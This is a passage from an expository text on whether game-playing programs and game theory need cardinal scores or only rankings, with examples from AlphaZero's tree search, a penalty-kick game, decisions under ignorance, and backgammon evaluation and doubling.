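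AlphaZero's training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between v and the result of the game. The v that minimises this on average is the mean result, so the values are estimates of expected results. This scale is suitable for averaging when the aim is to maximise the expected result.

Silver and colleagues also argue for averaging because a neural network's errors tend to cancel in an average over many positions, while minimax passes the largest errors up the tree. But the average also includes replies that a good opponent would never play, and earlier chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were much weaker than alpha-beta programs.

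Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 out of 1,000 against the 2016 champion version of Stockfish, while searching about a thousandth as many positions per second. That version of Stockfish had a handcrafted evaluation function, so the programs differed in evaluation as well as search, and the match can't show how much averaging contributed to AlphaZero's strength.

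### The balance with the exploration bonus

The second use of distances makes the search sensitive even to some positive affine transformations. Suppose the network gives equal probabilities to a position's two moves, and C is 1. The first move has 11 visits and a mean of 0.30, and the second has 5 visits and a mean of 0.10. The bonuses are 0.17 and 0.33, so the totals are 0.47 and 0.43, and the next simulation goes to the first move. If every score is halved, the totals become 0.32 and 0.38, and the next simulation goes to the second move.

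Halving C as well would fix this, just as doubling the margin fixed futility pruning in the last section. Programmers do adjust C in this way. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) starts C at 2.5, scaled up from DeepMind's earlier work to suit a larger range of values.

The position of zero on the scale can also affect the search. In the pseudocode of *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020), every move has a mean of 0 before its first visit. This treats an untried move as a draw on a scale from −1 to 1, but would treat it as a certain loss on a scale from 0 to 1, making the program slower to try it.

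### What happens with more simulations

The scale matters less as the search goes on. *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006) introduced UCT, a version of Monte Carlo tree search with a different exploration bonus. It treats the choice of move in each position like a choice between slot machines with unknown payouts. A player should mostly use the machine with the best average so far, but sometimes try the others in case the early results were misleading.

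Their main theorem covers a single decision-maker who acts for a limited number of steps, with rewards scaled between 0 and 1. As the number of simulations n grows, the probability of choosing the wrong first action tends to zero, and the average value at the top of the tree tends to the value of the best possible play, with an error of order (log n)/n. The paper only sketches the proof.

The mean approaches the maximum because the search gives a shrinking share of its simulations to inferior moves. It returns to one only when the bonus makes up for the lower mean. Under UCT, the expected number of these visits grows only like log n, so their share of all n visits tends to zero. In a two-player game, the same process should push the mean towards the highest value where White moves and the lowest where Black moves. In the limit, the search makes the minimax choice, which depends only on the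 order of the scores.

In the example above, Black's better reply to B leaves White with 0.1, and the search gradually sends more of B's simulations there. If the values stay the same, A has the higher mean once this reply has more than 43 per cent of B's visits, or more than 62 per cent with squared scores. Both versions end up choosing A, but if the program stops when the share is between these two numbers, the mean of the original scores favours A while the mean of the squared scores favours B.

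The time the search needs to find the best move also depends on the gaps between move values. In Kocsis and Szepesvári's bound on the number of visits to an inferior move, the main term is proportional to 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between that move's value and the best one. If a relabelling shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.01, this term becomes a hundred times larger. The actual number of visits may be far below the bound, but a guarantee that the search eventually finds the best move does not ensure that it will do so within 800 simulations.

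AlphaZero's bonus differs from the one in the theorem and gives inferior moves a larger share of the visits. Suppose a position has two moves whose values stay fixed 0.1 apart, the network gives the better one a probability of 0.7, and C is 1. After 800 simulations, about 66 will have gone to the worse move, or about 107 if the gap is 0.05. In both cases, the position's average score is still below the value of the better move.

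Kocsis and Szepesvári tested search methods on artificial two-player game trees, some with 2 moves per position and a depth of 20, others with 8 moves and a depth of 8. UCT examined about as many final positions as alpha-beta needed before its error rate reached zero. Plain Monte Carlo search levelled off at a substantial error rate. Like UCT, it averages scores, but it tries all moves equally often instead of shifting its visits towards the better ones, so its averages don't approach the minimax values.

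### What a draw is worth

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's earlier program for Go, estimated the probability of winning. Its games ended only in wins or losses, so this probability was already a risk utility. Chess also has draws, and if a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, a draw can be worth any value d in between. AlphaZero scored a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1, which puts the draw halfway, as the usual half point in chess tournaments does.

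If a program could search every line to the end of the game, minimax would choose the same moves for any draw value d between 0 and 1. When the program averages scores, its choice can depend on d. Suppose a quiet line gives White a 10 per cent chance of winning and an 85 per cent chance of a draw, while a sharp line gives 40 per cent and 20 per cent. The quiet line is worth 0.10 + 0.85d and the sharp one 0.40 + 0.20d. The quiet line is slightly better at d = 0.5, by 0.525 to 0.5, but the sharp line is better when d is below about 0.46.

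A player who must win the last round to take the tournament should therefore choose the sharp line, because a draw is worth little more to them than a loss. In principle, a standard gamble would measure the player's d.

AlphaZero's network can't be used for players with different values of d, because it combines the three outcomes into one number. A guaranteed draw and an even chance of winning or losing both have a value of 0. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's approach, has kept the outcomes separate since February 2019. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) explains that the network now predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) gives an example in which these are 39.5, 32.4 and 28.1 per cent. The position is worth about 0.56 if a draw counts as half a win,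 but about 0.40 if it counts as a loss.

Since March 2020, users have been able to change the value of a draw. In version 0.30, a setting of 0.0 gives normal chess scoring. A setting of −1.0 makes a draw as bad as a loss for White, as in Armageddon games, where Black wins the match with a draw. The original setting disappointed the developers because it had little effect on the engine's choice of openings.

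Version 0.30 therefore added a feature called contempt, which adjusts the predicted chances to account for a difference in strength between the players. Unlike the draw setting, which changes the value of a draw, contempt changes its estimated probability. Either can make the engine avoid a drawish line, so it may be impossible to tell from the moves alone which setting is responsible.

### Searching with only the order

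In *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018) tried to build a tree search that doesn't depend on the distances between scores, by replacing the means with comparisons. In each position, their program selects two moves, runs simulations through both and records only which one led to the better result. It then favours the moves that win these comparisons.

In tests on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid, an ordinary Monte Carlo search used estimates of the distance to the solution, while a preference-based program relied only on which of two estimates was better. With the best settings for each, the ordinary search did somewhat better when the programs could simulate at most about 1,000 moves per turn, although both usually failed. With more simulated moves, the preference-based program was typically slightly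 ahead. It also coped better with poorly chosen settings. Its main drawback is that it follows two moves from every position, so the number of simulations per round grows exponentially with the depth of the tree.

Joppen and Fürnkranz (2021), in *Ordinal Monte Carlo Tree Search*, avoid this growth by following one path at a time and comparing its result with stored results from earlier simulations. They replace each move's mean with its Borda score, the probability that a random result of this move beats a random result of another available move, with ties counting half:

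B(a) = average over all other moves b of [Pr(Xₐ > X_b) + ½ Pr(Xₐ = X_b)].

In the earlier example, A and B both have a Borda score of one half, whether or not the outcome scores are squared. Since the Borda score is always a probability, rescoring the outcomes also doesn't change its balance with the exploration bonus.

Joppen and Fürnkranz tested this search on seven video games, each with four computing budgets. Its average rank among five programs was 1.6, compared with 2.5 for ordinary Monte Carlo search. They argue that ordinary search is often too cautious. If a character can either jump over a deadly gap or stand still, a few simulated deaths can pull the average score for jumping below that for standing still, even when most jumps succeed.

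But the comparison depends on the numbers that ordinary search averaged. The experiment scored games from 0 to 1, with losses in the bottom third, unfinished games in the middle third and wins in the top third. Joppen and Fürnkranz acknowledge that other numbers would probably have improved the ordinary search. Their results show that using only the order of outcomes can beat using badly chosen distances between them, which is useful when nobody knows the right distances. However, ordinal search did worse in a digging game called Boulderchase, where it won 62.5 per cent of games with the largest budget and ordinary search won 75 per cent.

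An algorithm that discards the distances between outcomes still makes trade-offs between them. Joppen and Fürnkranz discuss a medical treatment that can leave a patient healthy, unchanged or dead. They present an ordinal scale as a way to avoid setting an exchange rate between cures and deaths, which any numerical scores would imply. But they point out that an algorithm using plain Borda scores will choose treatment over no treatment whenever it cures more than half of the patients, even if the other 49 per cent die. For this choice, the algorithm acts like an agent whose risk utility for "unchanged" is exactly halfway between death and health. That value comes from the algorithm, since the ordering of the outcomes doesn't imply it.

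Their remedy adds information about distance. A hierarchical version first rules out treatments with significantly more deaths, then compares the rest on all outcomes. In a simulation with 500 treatment choices per run, the plain ordinal algorithm caused about 84 deaths at its best setting for well-being, and an algorithm that averaged scores caused about 80. The hierarchical version caused about 5 at the same setting, with an average well-being of 0.70 instead of 0.78.

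Averaging remains the norm in more recent work. *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (2025) calls AlphaZero's type of selection formula the most common. *Preference Construction* (2025) uses Monte Carlo tree search to decide which two options a person should compare next. The person's answers are ordinal, but the search chooses questions by averaging a numerical reward that measures how much each question would reduce uncertainty about the person's preferences.

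## A penalty kick: when game theory needs cardinal payoffs

AlphaZero averages scores because that makes its search work well, although an unlimited minimax search could play perfect chess using only the order of the scores. In a penalty kick, the players need averages no matter how well they can calculate. The kicker and the goalkeeper each choose a side before seeing what the other does. An opponent can exploit a predictable player, so both do best to choose partly at random. This makes the result a lottery, and knowing only the order of the outcomes is often not enough to tell which of two lotteries is better.

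Many games don't have this problem. Bonanno's *Game Theory* (2015) covers the basics in two parts, one on ordinal payoffs and one on cardinal payoffs. The cardinal part begins where players start to use mixed strategies. A strategy is a complete plan for playing a game. A pure strategy leaves nothing to chance, while a mixed strategy chooses between pure strategies at random.

### Taking turns

Backward induction solves games in which players take turns, see every earlier move and face no chance events. It starts with the last decisions, where each player picks the outcome they like best. It then treats those choices as known and moves on to the decisions just before them. Minimax search is the special case of two players with opposite interests.

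In one of Bonanno's examples, two business partners, Amy and Beth, divide assets worth $100,000. Amy can offer an even split or a 70–30 split in her own favour, and Beth can accept or go to court. The court would typically award Amy 60 per cent, and each partner would pay $20,000 in legal fees, leaving Amy with $40,000 and Beth with $20,000. If both care only about money, Beth will accept either offer, so Amy should ask for 70 per cent. But if Beth would rather go to court than accept 30 per cent, Amy should offer half. Amy needs to know whether Beth prefers going to court or accepting 30 per cent, but not how strongly. Transforming Amy's payoffs with one strictly increasing function and Beth's with another would not change the solution.

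*Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) found that Ernst Zermelo never used this method, though many textbooks credit it to his 1913 paper on chess. Zermelo asked what makes a position winning and how many moves the win can take. He argued that White never needs more moves to win than there are positions, because a longer game would repeat a position, and White could have played the first time the way he played the second. Dénes König objected that Black might not play the same way both times, and László Kalmár later completed the argument. Kalmár also clearly stated what people now call Zermelo's theorem: in every position, either one player can force a win or both can avoid losing.

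According to Schwalbe and Walker, the first proof by backward induction seems to be in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information* (1960) uses Harold Kuhn's name for the general result that a finite game of this kind always has an equilibrium in pure strategies.

### Equilibria and saddle points

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player could do better by changing strategy alone. To check a pure equilibrium, one only needs to know how each player ranks the outcomes. *A Complete Characterization of Nash Solutions in Ordinal Games* (Peterson, 2005) gives an example in which two prisoners get two years each if both keep quiet and five years each if both talk. If only one talks, that prisoner gets one year and the other gets ten. Talking shortens a prisoner's sentence whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium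 is for both to talk. Changing the ten years to fifty would not change the equilibrium, because each prisoner would still rank the outcomes in the same order.

The theory of games between opponents also begins with rankings alone. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, call a two-player game strictly competitive if the players rank its results in opposite orders. In a pure equilibrium of such a game, each player uses a maximin strategy, which is one whose worst result is at least as good as that of any other strategy.

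In a table of one player's payoffs, this kind of equilibrium is called a saddle point, an entry that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. The table below gives the chances of scoring for a kicker who shoots poorly to the right. Left and right are from the kicker's point of view.

| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.5 | 0.4 |

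The 0.6 is a saddle point, since the kicker would score less often by switching to the right and the keeper would concede more often by diving right. Applying a strictly increasing function to the chances doesn't move the saddle point, because the lowest entry in each row and the highest in each column stay where they are.

### A kicker with two good sides

Now suppose that practice raises the 0.5 to 0.8.

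| | Keeper dives left | Keeper dives right |
|---|---|---|
| Kick left | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Kick right | 0.8 | 0.4 |

This table has no saddle point. If the kicker goes left, the keeper should dive left, but then the kicker should go right, so the keeper should dive right, and the kicker should go left again. Durieu and colleagues study such best-response cycles in *Ordinal Games*, where preferences are only rankings. A finite game without such a cycle always has a pure equilibrium.

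The order of the payoffs in this table is not enough because the players choose at the same time. It would be enough if they took turns. The kicker would score with probability at most 0.6 if the keeper could wait for the shot, and 0.8 if the kicker could wait for the dive, and both numbers are entries in the table.

*Ordinal games and generalized Nash and Stackelberg solutions* (Cruz and Simaan, 2000) develops a theory of two-player games for cases where nobody can write down a payoff function. Simaan's student Peterson set out to classify these games by their pure equilibria. With two strategies per player and no ties, there are 16 possible games if we record only which reply each player prefers to each of the other's choices. Twelve have one pure equilibrium, two have two, and two, including the penalty kick, have none.

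The order can still rule out some kicks. A player should clearly avoid a strategy if a single alternative does better against everything the opponent might do. Börgers (1993), in *Pure Strategy Dominance*, found a more powerful test for when only the players' rankings are known. A player should never use a strategy if, for every set of choices the player might think the opponent could make, some other pure strategy, which may differ from set to set, is at least as good against all the choices in the set and better against at least one.

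Suppose the kicker can also take a softer shot to the left, which scores with probability 0.6 if the keeper dives left and 0.7 if he dives right. The hard shot to the left scores equally often against a dive to the left and more often against a dive to the right, so it is better than the soft shot if there is any chance that the keeper dives right. If he is certain to dive left, shooting right is better than the soft shot. The soft shot is therefore never the best choice, and it fails Börgers's test. The ranking alone can't exclude a strategy that passes, because that strategy is the best choice for some beliefs about the opponent and some utilities that fit the ranking.

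### How often to kick left

Let p be the probability that the kicker goes left. If the keeper dives left, the chance of scoring is

0.6p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.2p,

and if he dives right, it is

0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.5p.

As p increases, the first falls and the second rises, so the lower of the two is highest when they are equal. This happens at p = 4/7, or about 0.571, where the kicker scores with probability 0.686 whichever way the keeper dives. By the same calculation, the keeper does best to dive left with probability 5/7, which holds the kicker to the same 0.686.

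The two results agree because of the minimax theorem, which von Neumann published in 1928. It applies to any finite two-player game that is zero-sum, meaning that the players' payoffs always add up to zero. In such a game, the highest average payoff that one player can guarantee by mixing equals the lowest average that the other player can hold them to.

Write a and b for the scores after a kick to the left (with the keeper diving left and right), and c and d for those after a kick to the right. The general solution for games with this cycle is

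p = (c − d) / [(c − d) + (b − a)].

This depends only on the ratio of two differences, so a positive affine transformation does not change it, but other relabellings can. In each row below, the kicker computes p from a different set of scores with the same order. The last column gives the real chance of scoring if the keeper works out p and dives to the side that makes a goal less likely.

| Scores replacing 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | Probability of kicking left | Guaranteed chance of scoring |
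|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.571 | 0.686 |
| 0.16, 0.36, 0.64, 0.81 (squares) | 0.516 | 0.658 |
| 0, 8, 9, 10 | 0.818 | 0.636 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | 0.182 | 0.491 |

Squaring the chances lowers the kicker's probability of scoring by nearly 3 percentage points. Using the last set of scores is worse than always kicking left, which would still score with probability 0.6. Suitable scores can produce any p strictly between 0 and 1, so the kicker can infer from the order of the four outcomes only that he should use both sides. The keeper can infer slightly more from this order, namely that he should dive left more than half the time under any relabelling that both players share.

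Allowing mixed strategies can also rule out a strategy that the order of the payoffs alone can't. Suppose a kick down the middle scores with probability 0.65 whichever way the keeper dives. The kicker should never use it, because the best mixture of left and right guarantees 0.686. But it passes Börgers's test, since neither left nor right beats it against both dives. If the payoffs 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.9 became 0, 8, 8.9, 9 and 10, their order would stay the same, but the best mixture of left and right would guarantee only about 8.2, less than the 8.9 from the middle.

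### Where the distances come from

A mixed strategy turns even a game without dice into a choice between lotteries. Von Neumann and Morgenstern therefore needed payoffs whose averages match the players' preferences between lotteries. Risk utility provides such payoffs, which is why their book about games contains a theory of utility. Assuming cardinal utility is stronger than assuming a ranking of outcomes, but the difference is easy to overlook because writing a real number for each outcome looks like mere notation. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) admits that assuming cardinal utility in this way "begs an apology".

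If the players care only about whether the ball goes in, nobody has to measure their utilities, because with two outcomes the scoring probabilities are already risk utilities. With a third outcome, those probabilities might not be enough. If the kicker would rather have the shot saved than miss the goal, the analysis also needs a utility for a save, somewhere between those of a miss and a goal.

When the payoffs are only ranks, the distances between them have to come from another source. *Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Ben Amor, Fargier and Sabbadin, 2017) gives an example in which an established firm and a newcomer each choose packaging X or Y. The established firm wants the products to look alike, and the newcomer wants them to look different. The newcomer's payoffs, on a scale from 0 to 4, are as follows.

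| | Newcomer picks X | Newcomer picks Y |
|---|---|---|
| Established firm picks X | 2 | 4 |
| Established firm picks Y | 3 | 0 |

In a mixed equilibrium, each player's probabilities leave the other indifferent between the strategies that the other mixes. If the established firm picks X with probability p, the newcomer is indifferent when 2p + 3(1 − p) = 4p, which gives p = 0.6. Raising the 4 to 5 lowers p to 0.5, and raising it to 6 lowers p to 0.43. The newcomer ranks the outcomes the same way each time, but the established firm goes from favouring X to favouring Y, although none of its own payoffs have changed. The newcomer's probabilities stay at one half.

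Ben Amor and colleagues responded by defining a mixed equilibrium that needs no averages. Each player grades their own actions by how willing they are to play them, using the same ordered scale as for payoffs. The opponent treats these grades as degrees of plausibility and looks at the worst outcome, giving less weight to implausible ones. An equilibrium of this kind always exists, and a computer can find one in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method is known for ordinary mixed equilibria.

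This won't help a penalty taker much, though. Ben Amor and colleagues consider a game where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the only equilibrium of the new kind, both players leave both actions fully open, and each gets the lowest possible value. This equilibrium doesn't specify how often to choose either action. Ben Amor and colleagues interpret their equilibria as commitments made while negotiating, for games that people play only once. The method also has to compare degrees of plausibility with levels of payoff, which a ranking of outcomes doesn't show how to do.

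### When a game is zero-sum

If the kicker's payoff is the chance of scoring and the keeper's is minus that chance, the penalty kick is a zero-sum game. Multiplying the kicker's payoffs by ten leaves both players' preferences and the equilibrium unchanged, but the game is no longer zero-sum, or even constant-sum. When both go left, the payoffs are now 6 and −0.6, which add up to 5.4. When the kicker goes left and the keeper right, they are 9 and −0.9, which add up to 8.1. Whether a game is zero-sum therefore depends partly on the units chosen for each player's payoffs.

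Strict competition is more durable, because it survives any strictly increasing relabelling of each player's payoffs, even if the two players' relabellings differ. But players who rank all certain outcomes in opposite orders may still agree about lotteries. Suppose two chess players each value a draw at 0.6, on a scale where a loss is 0 and a win is 1. Both would rather draw than let a fair coin decide the winner, so they have a reason to agree to a draw. Rescaling can make the game zero-sum only if the two players' values for a draw add up to 1, as 0.6 and 0.4 do.

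With just two outcomes, this can't happen. If the kicker wants a goal and the keeper doesn't, the kicker prefers whichever lottery makes a goal more likely and the keeper prefers the other one. Opposite rankings of the outcomes therefore guarantee opposite rankings of the lotteries, so von Neumann's theorem applies to the penalty kick whatever units the payoffs are in.

### Choosing without probabilities

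People can also use maximin when they face uncertainty instead of an opponent. Decision theorists call this choice under ignorance when someone can list the possible situations but can't give them probabilities. Suppose a farmer must choose between two crops without knowing how likely a dry year is. Crop A has a payoff of 0 in a dry year and 10 in a wet one, and crop B has payoffs of 1 and 2. A farmer using maximin compares the worst payoffs, 0 and 1, and picks B.

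Minimax regret compares each payoff with the best one available in the same situation. In a dry year, crop A's payoff is 1 less than crop B's. In a wet year, B's payoff is 8 less than A's. The largest regret is therefore 1 for A and 8 for B, so the rule picks A because its largest regret is smaller.

Now keep the order of the payoffs but replace 0, 1, 2 and 10 with 0, 9, 9.5 and 10.

| | Dry year | Wet year | Worst payoff | Largest regret |
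|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original scores | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B, original scores | 1 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| A, new scores | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| B, new scores | 9 | 9.5 | 9 | 0.5 |

Maximin picks B again, but minimax regret switches from A to B. Regrets are differences between payoffs, so only positive affine transformations are guaranteed to preserve their order.

Because maximin ignores distances, it would still choose B if A scored 1,000 in a wet year. This seems too cautious, because A scores only 1 less than B in a dry year. Minimax regret avoids this problem, but oddly, its choice between two options can change when a third is added, even if the third isn't chosen. With the original scores, suppose the farmer can also plant a crop C that scores 9.5 in a dry year and 0 in a wet one. The largest regrets become 9.5 for A, 8.5 for B and 10 for C, so the farmer now plants B instead of A.

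Maximin also requires the farmer to know whether a payoff in a dry year is better than one in a wet year. Minimax regret requires only the gaps between crops within each kind of year, measured in the same units. Suppose a subsidy added 20 to the dry-year payoff of both original crops. The regrets wouldn't change, because both crops get the same subsidy. But A would now pay 20 in dry years and 10 in wet years, and B would pay 21 and 2, so maximin would switch from B to A.

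## Backgammon: dice, the doubling cube and evaluators trained on comparisons

Unlike the farmer in the last section, who had no probabilities for dry and wet years, backgammon players know the probabilities in their game, because all the chance comes from two dice. They take turns rolling the dice and moving their checkers, 15 each, around the board in opposite directions. The first to take all their checkers off wins. An opponent who lands on a lone checker sends it back to the far end of the board.

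A program that looks ahead in backgammon has to average over the dice rolls, so it needs a cardinal scale. Players can also double the stakes during the game, and for that decision the program needs an estimate of its probability of winning, which a cardinal scale alone doesn't provide.

### Expectiminimax

Plain minimax has no rule for a position where the next event is a roll of the dice. Donald Michie added one in 1966 with an algorithm called expectiminimax. It puts a chance node in the tree wherever a player rolls, and scores the node as the average of the scores below it, weighted by their probabilities. Two dice give 21 different rolls. Each double, such as 3-3, has a probability of 1/36, and every other roll has a probability of 2/36. Where a player chooses a move, the algorithm takes the highest or lowest score, as in chess. Helmert (2025) points out in *Board Games* that if the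 search reaches the end of the game, White can secure at least the score at the top of the tree on average, however Black plays.

Weld shows why the scale now matters. Suppose White has two moves, each followed by a chance event with two equally likely results.

| Scores | First move | Second move | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 or 40 | 20 or 30 | 20, 25 |
| x² | 0 or 1,600 | 400 or 900 | 800, 650 |

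Squaring the scores changes the choice from the second move to the first. The first move has the higher average exactly when the step from 30 to 40 is larger than the step from 0 to 20. The order of the four results doesn't determine which step is larger.

Backgammon programs can't avoid the problem by searching to the end of the game. Each roll allows about 20 legal plays on average, and there are many possible rolls, so each turn multiplies the number of positions by several hundred (Tesauro, 1995, *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*). That is far more than in chess, so the programs look only a turn or two ahead and depend heavily on their evaluation functions.

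### Pruning at a chance node

In chess, alpha-beta can abandon a move as soon as it finds one sufficiently strong reply. One bad roll doesn't rule out a backgammon move in the same way, because the other rolls might make up for it. In 1983 Bruce Ballard showed how to prune anyway, provided that the program knows the lowest and highest scores any position can have. Call these L and U. If a chance node has n equally likely results, and the program has scored k of them with a total of s, the node's average must lie between

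[s + (n − k)L] / n and [s + (n − k)U] / n.

The program can stop searching a chance node as soon as the range of its possible average scores shows that the node won't affect the choice of move. Suppose White already has a move worth 25, and another move leads to two equally likely results, the first of which scores 5. If no position can score above 40, the average is at most 22.5, and the program can skip the second result. Without an upper limit, the second result could raise the average above 25, so the program would have to evaluate it.

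Alpha-beta in chess prunes the same branches after any strictly increasing transformation of the scores, but this method doesn't. If we square them all, White's first move is worth 625, the known result is worth 25 and the limit becomes 1,600. The average could now be as high as 812.5, which is above 625, so the program has to score the second result as well.

### The doubling cube

Backgammon players often bet on the game and use a doubling cube to keep track of the stake. Either player can offer to double it. The opponent can then refuse and lose the current stake at once, or accept and play on for twice as much, with the exclusive right to make the next double.

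Take the simplest case, in which the current stake is 1 point, nobody will double again, and every win counts the same. Let p be the chance that the player who receives the offer wins. Refusing loses 1 point for certain. Accepting wins 2 points with probability p and loses 2 otherwise, which averages

2p − 2(1 − p) = 2(2p − 1).

This is at least −1 when p is at least 0.25. A player should therefore accept if the chance of winning is at least 25 per cent, even though accepting at 25 per cent loses a point on average.

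An offer to double is a standard gamble with the probabilities unstated. The player who receives it compares a certain loss of 1 with a gamble between winning 2 and losing 2, and a loss of 1 lies a quarter of the way from the worst result to the best. If this is the last chance to double, a player should offer with any winning chance above 50 per cent, and the opponent should refuse if that chance is above 75 per cent.

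A ranking of moves isn't enough to answer either question. Tesauro's *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning* (1992) gives an example of two neural networks that estimate White's chance of winning after two possible moves.

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| True chance of winning | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| Network 1 | 0.842 | 0.843 |
| Network 2 | 0.719 | 0.621 |

The first network picks the wrong move although its estimates are very accurate, while the second picks the right move despite large errors. Suppose White offers to double in a position with the true chance and the two estimates from the column for move A. Black wins only 15.4 per cent of the time and should refuse. With the first network's estimate, Black does refuse. The second network, despite choosing the better move, puts Black's chance at 28.1 per cent, so Black accepts and loses an average of 1.38 points instead of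 1.

### Gammons and redoubling

A win counts double if the loser hasn't taken any checkers off, which players call a gammon. (There is also a triple win, the backgammon, but it is rare.) Suppose the player who accepts a double has a probability g of losing a gammon and no chance of winning one. Accepting now averages 2(2p − 1 − g), so the player needs

p ≥ 0.25 + g/2.

With a 20 per cent risk of losing a gammon, a player needs a 35 per cent chance of winning to accept a double, instead of 25 per cent. The decision therefore depends on the gammon risk as well as the chance of winning, and can differ between two positions with the same winning chances.

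The right to redouble makes accepting more attractive. Its value is easiest to see in a simplified game without gammons, where the winning chances drift smoothly instead of jumping with each roll. Let t be the lowest chance at which a player should accept. Someone who accepts at t can wait until their chance reaches 1 − t and redouble, at which point the opponent may as well give up 2 points. A winning chance doesn't tend to rise or fall on average, so it reaches 1 − t before 0 with probability t/(1 − t). The player wins 2 in that case and loses 2 otherwise. Accepting at t has to be exactly as good as refusing, so

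4t/(1 − t) − 2 = −1,

which gives t = 0.2. Real dice often carry the player past the best moment to redouble, so in real games without gammons the figure usually falls between 0.2 and 0.25.

All these calculations treat points as risk utility, which is reasonable when people play for small amounts of money. In a match to a fixed number of points, a player who needs only one more gains nothing extra by winning a gammon, so they should choose moves differently than when playing for money.

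BKG, a backgammon program that Hans Berliner developed in the 1970s, divided positions into classes and scored each class with its own formula. The formulas ranked positions well within a class, but BKG handled moves from one class to another poorly. It avoided temporary risks unless they were forced, because its scoring accounted for the danger but not for what a successful risk would gain. In Berliner (1977), *Experiences in Evaluation with BKG, a Program That Plays Backgammon*, the solution is to use each formula only to pick the best position in its class, then compare these few positions by their expected results.

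In one of his examples, White can run with a checker and leave it exposed to 16 of Black's 36 equally likely throws. If Black misses, White wins with probability 0.85. If Black hits, White has to escape on the next roll, with probability 2/36, to get back to an even game. Otherwise Black will double and White will have to resign. The run is therefore worth

20/36 × 0.85 + 16/36 × 2/36 × 0.5 = 0.48.

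Waiting a turn comes to 0.57, so White should wait. Berliner counted a trapped White checker as a certain loss, because chances below 25 per cent are worth nothing once the opponent can double. He warned that the probabilities in this example were crude, but comparing classes required some probabilities. He wrote that doubling takes an understanding of the position, "not just the ability to discriminate the best move".

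### Learning from an expert's moves

Neural networks let programmers avoid writing the formulas by hand. The first network of this type, which Tesauro and Sejnowski describe in *A 'Neural' Network that Learns to Play Backgammon*, learned from moves that an expert had scored from −100 to +100. Scoring moves this way is slow, and the training set must include plenty of bad moves as well as good ones, or the network tends to score everything highly. Tesauro, in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, added the more basic objection that many experts naturally choose between moves and don't think in numerical scores at all.

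His alternative was to record an expert's moves and teach a network that the position after the chosen move is better than the position after any other legal move. The network receives two positions, a and b, and should output 1 if a is better and 0 if b is. An ordinary network might contradict itself by preferring a to b, b to c and c to a, or by changing its answer when the two positions swap places. Tesauro prevented both by building the network from two identical halves. Each half reduces one position to a single number, and the output depends on the difference:

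output = σ(s(a) − s(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Real numbers have a consistent order, so the preferences do too. Swapping the positions changes the output from y to 1 − y. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, which most reward models also use.

Tesauro created the training data by playing both sides of 400 games and recording his preferred moves. He left out pure races and sorted the remaining positions into five types, with a separate network for each. On test positions from the largest and most difficult type, the comparison network matched his choice 65 per cent of the time, against 58 per cent for an older network trained on scored moves. The comparison network had about 300 weights, compared with 8,000 in the older one. It did slightly worse than the older network in positions where the opponent was taking checkers off, matching his choice 54 per cent of the time against 56.

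The complete program won 64 per cent of 2,000 games against Gammontool, a commercial program from Sun Microsystems, while the older networks had won 59 per cent of 500. Against Tesauro, it won about 42 per cent of games, up from an estimated 35. The older program had made a terrible blunder in about every second game, often for no apparent reason. The new one blundered less often, and Tesauro could usually see why.

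Neurogammon, which learned from expert data of this type, won the backgammon event at the first Computer Olympiad in London in 1989, beating all five of its opponents. Tesauro (1989), in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad*, calls it the first learning program to win a tournament. It used neural networks trained on expert data for both moves and doubling decisions. Expert cube decisions contain information that expert moves don't, because a player who accepts a double has judged the position to be above the threshold for accepting, while choosing a move only requires judging it better than the alternatives.

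### What the comparisons leave open

Tesauro was optimistic about what the half-networks had learned. Each one scores a position without comparing it to alternatives, which he called an absolute evaluation. He wrote that, to the extent that this evaluation was accurate, the network had the intrinsic understanding of a position needed to use the doubling cube.

But the training never tests whether the scores are accurate in the sense that the cube requires. If we add 10 to every score, every difference stays the same, and so does every output. Comparisons therefore can't determine which score corresponds to an even game, or to a 25 per cent chance of winning. If the expert's choices are perfectly consistent, they don't fix the unit either. In a network without hidden units, the score is a weighted sum of the position's features, and each choice requires only that

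w · (x(a) − x(b)) > 0,

where w is the list of weights and x lists the features. Doubling all the weights satisfies exactly the same requirements.

The expert also compares only positions that the same roll can produce, so the comparisons don't directly rank positions from different rolls. Suppose White's two options after one roll win with probability 0.90 and 0.88, and after another roll, in a much worse game, with probability 0.20 and 0.15. A network that scored these four positions 3.0, 2.9, 4.0 and 3.5 would make both choices correctly while rating the losing positions above the winning ones. Such results are unlikely in practice because the network is designed to score every position with the same weights, but this doesn't turn its scores into probabilities.

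A program that scores the position after each legal move and picks the best needs only the order of the scores. Tesauro's comparison program worked this way, so order was enough even in a game with dice. The lack of meaningful distances between scores would matter if the same program averaged its scores over the opponent's next roll, and the lack of winning probabilities matters once a player offers a double.

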